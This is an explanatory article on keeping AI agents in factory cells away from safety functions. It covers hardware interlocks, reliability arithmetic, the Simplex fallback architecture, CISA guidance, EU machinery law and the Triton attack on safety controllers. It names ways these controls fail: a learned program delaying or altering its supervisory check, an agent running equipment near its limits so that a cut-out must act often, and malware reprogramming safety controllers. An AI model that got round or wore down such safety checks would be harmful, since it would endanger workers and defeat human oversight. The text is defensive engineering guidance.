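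The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires most of this. A component failure must also stop the machine or prevent it from starting, so a broken wire has the same effect as an open door.

An agent's commands take a different route, through OPC UA to the ordinary controller, which then signals the drive to turn the spindle. The drive turns it only if there is a start command and the safety relay permits movement. An agent can supply the start command, but it cannot write to any variable that would make the relay treat the door as closed. The relay blocks movement while the door is open, even if the agent has a perfect trust score or a stolen certificate, or the plant manager has given an urgent order. The relay can still report its state to the agents, so the scheduling agent can find out why the machine has stopped.

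The separation is less visible in newer controllers that run the ordinary program and the safety program in one housing. In these controllers, it depends on certified partitions, passwords and a checksum of the safety program. An agent that helps engineers write controller code works close to the safety program, so the plant should give the agent an account that can't open that program.

The Machinery Regulation also requires a machine's stop controls to stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. If the robot could reach a person at the mill's open door, it has to stop too, even if the orchestrator gave it a separate job. The emergency stop is legally only a backup to other protection, since somebody has to notice the danger and press it.

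### How long a record would have to be

A factory might want to let a very reliable agent take over part of this work, for example deciding from camera images whether the cell is empty. The 3/n bound applies to hours as well as tasks if the failure rate is constant, which is the usual assumption according to the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The table applies the bound to safety functions that have to work often or continuously.

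| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Years of one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 |

An agent that has run continuously for five years without a dangerous failure has operated for about 43,800 hours. This shows only that it fails dangerously less than once in 14,600 hours, which isn't enough even for SIL 1.

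A fleet of 1,000 machines could collect 3 million hours in about four months. But every machine would have to run the same version of the agent under similar conditions, and somebody would have to notice every dangerous failure, even when nobody was nearby. The trial would also expose people to the function before anyone had shown that it worked. If the agent failed dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the fleet would have its first dangerous failure after about four days on average.

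Good past behaviour therefore can't qualify an agent to act as a safety function.

### What design evidence supplies

The people who build door interlocks can't wait 340 years either. They measure the parts and calculate the reliability of the whole.

Suppose each of the two channels, from door contact to drive input, fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. The door opens at least once in an eight-hour shift, and each time the relay compares the contacts and blocks a restart if they disagree. The protection is lost only if both channels fail between two openings. If they fail independently, this happens about (1/100,000)² × 8 times per hour, or less than once in a billion hours.

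A single cause, such as coolant leaking into the switch, can disable both channels at once. If 2 percent of failures have such a shared cause, the protection fails about once in 5 million hours. That rate is within the limit for SIL 2, though far higher than the rate calculated for independent failures. The manufacturer can test the failure rate for one channel by running 100 channels for four months.

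This evidence is limited because engineers estimate the 2 percent partly by judgement, and the calculation covers only parts that break. A programming mistake is present in every copy from the start, so IEC 61508 also requires a controlled development process, with a written specification, reviews, tests and strict rules for later changes.

This method suits interlocks because they are simple. Engineers can test all 16 input combinations of an interlock with four on/off inputs. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, and it has no parts with known failure rates for the calculation.

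Some safety functions can use machine learning. European Union regulation covers safety components that use it and requires their makers to have them assessed by an outside body. A camera that detects people near a robot could be one such component. Its maker must supply evidence about its design and testing, and a trust score from production would not replace that evidence.

### The Simplex architecture

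Plants may still want the performance of a controller that nobody can fully verify. In a 2001 paper on the Simplex architecture, the computer scientist Lui Sha described a way to get that performance. Crenshaw (2008) calls the architecture a technique for combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other. An unproven controller normally runs the equipment while a simple, proven one stands by. A separate check switches control to the proven one before the system reaches an unrecoverable state.

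Suppose the cell's robot rides a carriage along a rail towards an end stop. A supplier's learned program drives the carriage as fast as it can. The proven controller can only brake, at 2 metres per second squared, and the check runs every 20 milliseconds.

Braking from 1 metre per second takes 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 metres, or 250 millimetres. The check has to switch earlier because the carriage keeps moving until the next check and may be speeding up. If its acceleration is at most 2 metres per second squared, it could cover another 20.4 millimetres before then and reach 1.04 metres per second, from which braking takes 270.4 millimetres. The limit at this speed is therefore about 291 millimetres.

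1. The carriage is 330 millimetres from the end, moving at 1 metre per second. The learned program keeps control.
2. The program should start to slow down, but a fault keeps the speed constant. At the next check the carriage is at 310 millimetres, which is still acceptable.
3. At 290 millimetres the check hands control to the proven controller.
4. The carriage brakes and stops 40 millimetres before the end.
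5. The learned program stays disconnected until an engineer has examined the fault. Otherwise it could keep driving the carriage back to the limit.

The check uses only position and speed, so it works equally well on a bad program and on one that an attacker has altered. It relies on several assumptions:

- The sensors measure position and speed correctly.
- The brake performs as expected. If oil on the rail cuts the braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, stopping takes 333 millimetres and the carriage hits the end.
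- The check runs on time, and the learned program can't delay it or change it.
- The model includes everything the carriage could hit. It doesn't include a toolbox that somebody has left on the rail.

Sha's argument is partly about where to spend effort. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on the paper, argues that a simple, reliable core improves reliability more surely than using several different programs. For example, suppose a program has a 90 percent chance of finishing a job, and its failure rate doubles if engineers spend half as much effort on it. If they split the effort among three such programs, each has only a 73 percent chance, and a majority vote of the three succeeds 82 percent of the time, even if their errors are independent. If they instead spend half the effort on a fallback that is a tenth as complex, the fallback works 98 percent of the time.

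Some aircraft use a similar division. The autopilot meets the highest certification level for software, but it takes steering commands from a guidance system that is too complex to certify to that level.

Simplex suits motion, temperature and pressure, where a few measurements and some physics describe the danger. It is much harder to apply to an orchestrator, because no formula gives the point at which a bad schedule becomes impossible to repair. A plant could still switch to a fixed dispatching rule when the queue gets too long, but this would protect output rather than people.

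### What nine agencies advised in December 2025

In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies also advised against using language models for safety decisions in operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment. The agencies warn that a language model can invent plausible but false data, and conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". That wording allows for an exception, but the guidance doesn't describe one.

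The agencies say people are responsible for functional safety and advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. If an AI system only recommends changes, its recommendations can go through the plant's existing approval process. The agencies urge more caution when AI directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If AI is changing the control logic, the plant should add points at which a safety threshold or another sensor's reading brings in a person.

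This advice is sensible, but a person can't step in within the 20 milliseconds of the carriage example, and people who approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them. Human oversight can therefore supplement safety functions but not replace them. CISA also warns that operators who depend on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. It recommends training them to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses, as the operator who hears the tool chattering already does.

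The agencies recommend that every process using AI be able to return to conventional automation or manual control as a fail-safe. The plant should decide in advance what level of poor AI performance triggers this switch, and its safety procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system. In the milling cell, the controller could use the fallback feed rate from the latest grant whenever the agents stop responding. The plant should practise switching to the fallback occasionally, because one that nobody has used for two years may not work.

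The guidance is voluntary, addresses critical infrastructure and gives no numerical limits for safe performance. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly concern office systems.

### European duties and dates

European law is binding, but most of the new duties haven't started yet.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Now | The Machinery Directive of 2006, and the AI Act's duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
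| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, in full |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for certain listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

The January date comes from CEGate's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a compliance blog. From then on, connecting a remote device to a machine must not create a hazardous situation, a rule that directly affects the builder's agent. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks. Machines designed to learn and work with some autonomy must stay within their defined task and movement space, and what they learn must not change the limits of safety functions in a way that could be dangerous. They must also keep, for a year, data on safety-related decisions made by software.

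*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, removed most of the high-risk duties that the AI Act would have added for machinery. It also directs the European Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

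Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change concerning because workers can die if the AI protecting them fails. But the new law requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so the effect depends mostly on how the Commission writes the requirements.

The law applies these stricter requirements to AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself a machine product that needs outside assessment. The European Union now does not count AI as a safety component if it is used only for purposes such as optimising performance or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The process agent probably isn't a safety component if it only proposes feed rates for a mill behind a working guard, but an agent that decides when the robot may enter a space shared with people probably is. Strong independent safety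 functions may therefore reduce a plant's legal duties.

The December 2027 date could also affect an orchestrator if a plant extended its trust scores from agents to technicians. The AI Act's high-risk uses include allocating tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits.

### Who answers when several suppliers are involved

The milling cell has a machine from one company, a robot from another and perhaps an orchestrator from a third. The Machinery Regulation counts machines as one machine if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole. Whoever puts the cell together is its manufacturer, even if that is the plant building it for its own use. The manufacturer has to assess the risks of the combination, including those that arise from the machines' interaction, and declare that the whole cell complies, even if each supplier has already made a declaration for its own part.

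A company that adds an orchestrator to an existing cell may become responsible for it as the manufacturer. Under European Union rules, this happens if the addition is a "substantial modification", which can be purely digital. The original manufacturer must not have foreseen the change, and the change must create or increase a risk that calls for certain kinds of new protection, such as guards that require altering the safety control system. An orchestrator that only reorders jobs wouldn't meet this test, but one that sends the robot into a walkway, so that the plant has to connect a new light curtain to the safety relay, probably would.

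The law has a gap in its rules on cooperation between machinery suppliers. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. That article no longer applies to machinery, and it isn't on the list of articles that the Commission must carry over.

A plant therefore has to get these terms through its contracts. CISA recommends defining the roles of the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and the integrator. Vendors should disclose the AI features in their products, report signs that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator switch those features off. The contract for the builder's agent should also require notice of model updates and access to the logs. Those contracts and national liability law, not the Machinery Regulation, determine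 who pays for an injury or a ruined mould.

### What safety functions leave open

When the energy agent lowered the spindle speed and the cutter broke, the door was shut and nobody was hurt. This could have happened with every safety function working correctly. Safety functions don't prevent scrap, tool wear or lost production, so the plant still needs locks and request checks to prevent them.

An emergency stop in the middle of a cut can break the tool and ruin the part, so unnecessary stops are expensive. Safety functions can also make people less safe if they get in the way so often that someone disables them. If an agent's schedule sends the operator through the locked door 40 times a day, somebody may eventually tape over the door's safety switch.

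An agent can weaken a safety function without changing it, by making the machine depend on it more often. Suppose a cut-out stops the spindle when it exceeds the tool's safe speed, but fails 1 time in 1,000. If the cut-out has to act once a year, it will fail about once in 1,000 years. If an agent runs the spindle so close to the limit that the cut-out has to act every week, it will fail about once in 19 years. The plant should count how often each safety function acts and reassess it if the number rises after the plant introduces an agent.

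Attackers can also target the safety system directly. In 2017 intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia gained access to a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. Their malware, known as Triton, could read and change the program inside those controllers. The attack came to light because some controllers detected a fault and shut the process down, as designed. If the intruders had avoided that fault, they might have been able to disable the protection without anyone noticing.

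The failure rates behind a safety integrity level cover faults but not sabotage, so the Triton malware could have defeated a safety function that met its required level. The controllers it attacked had a key switch that could block program changes, but the switch was set to allow them. A plant can leave that switch in the blocking position, keep the key in a locked cabinet, and give no agent an account on the computer that programs the safety controllers.
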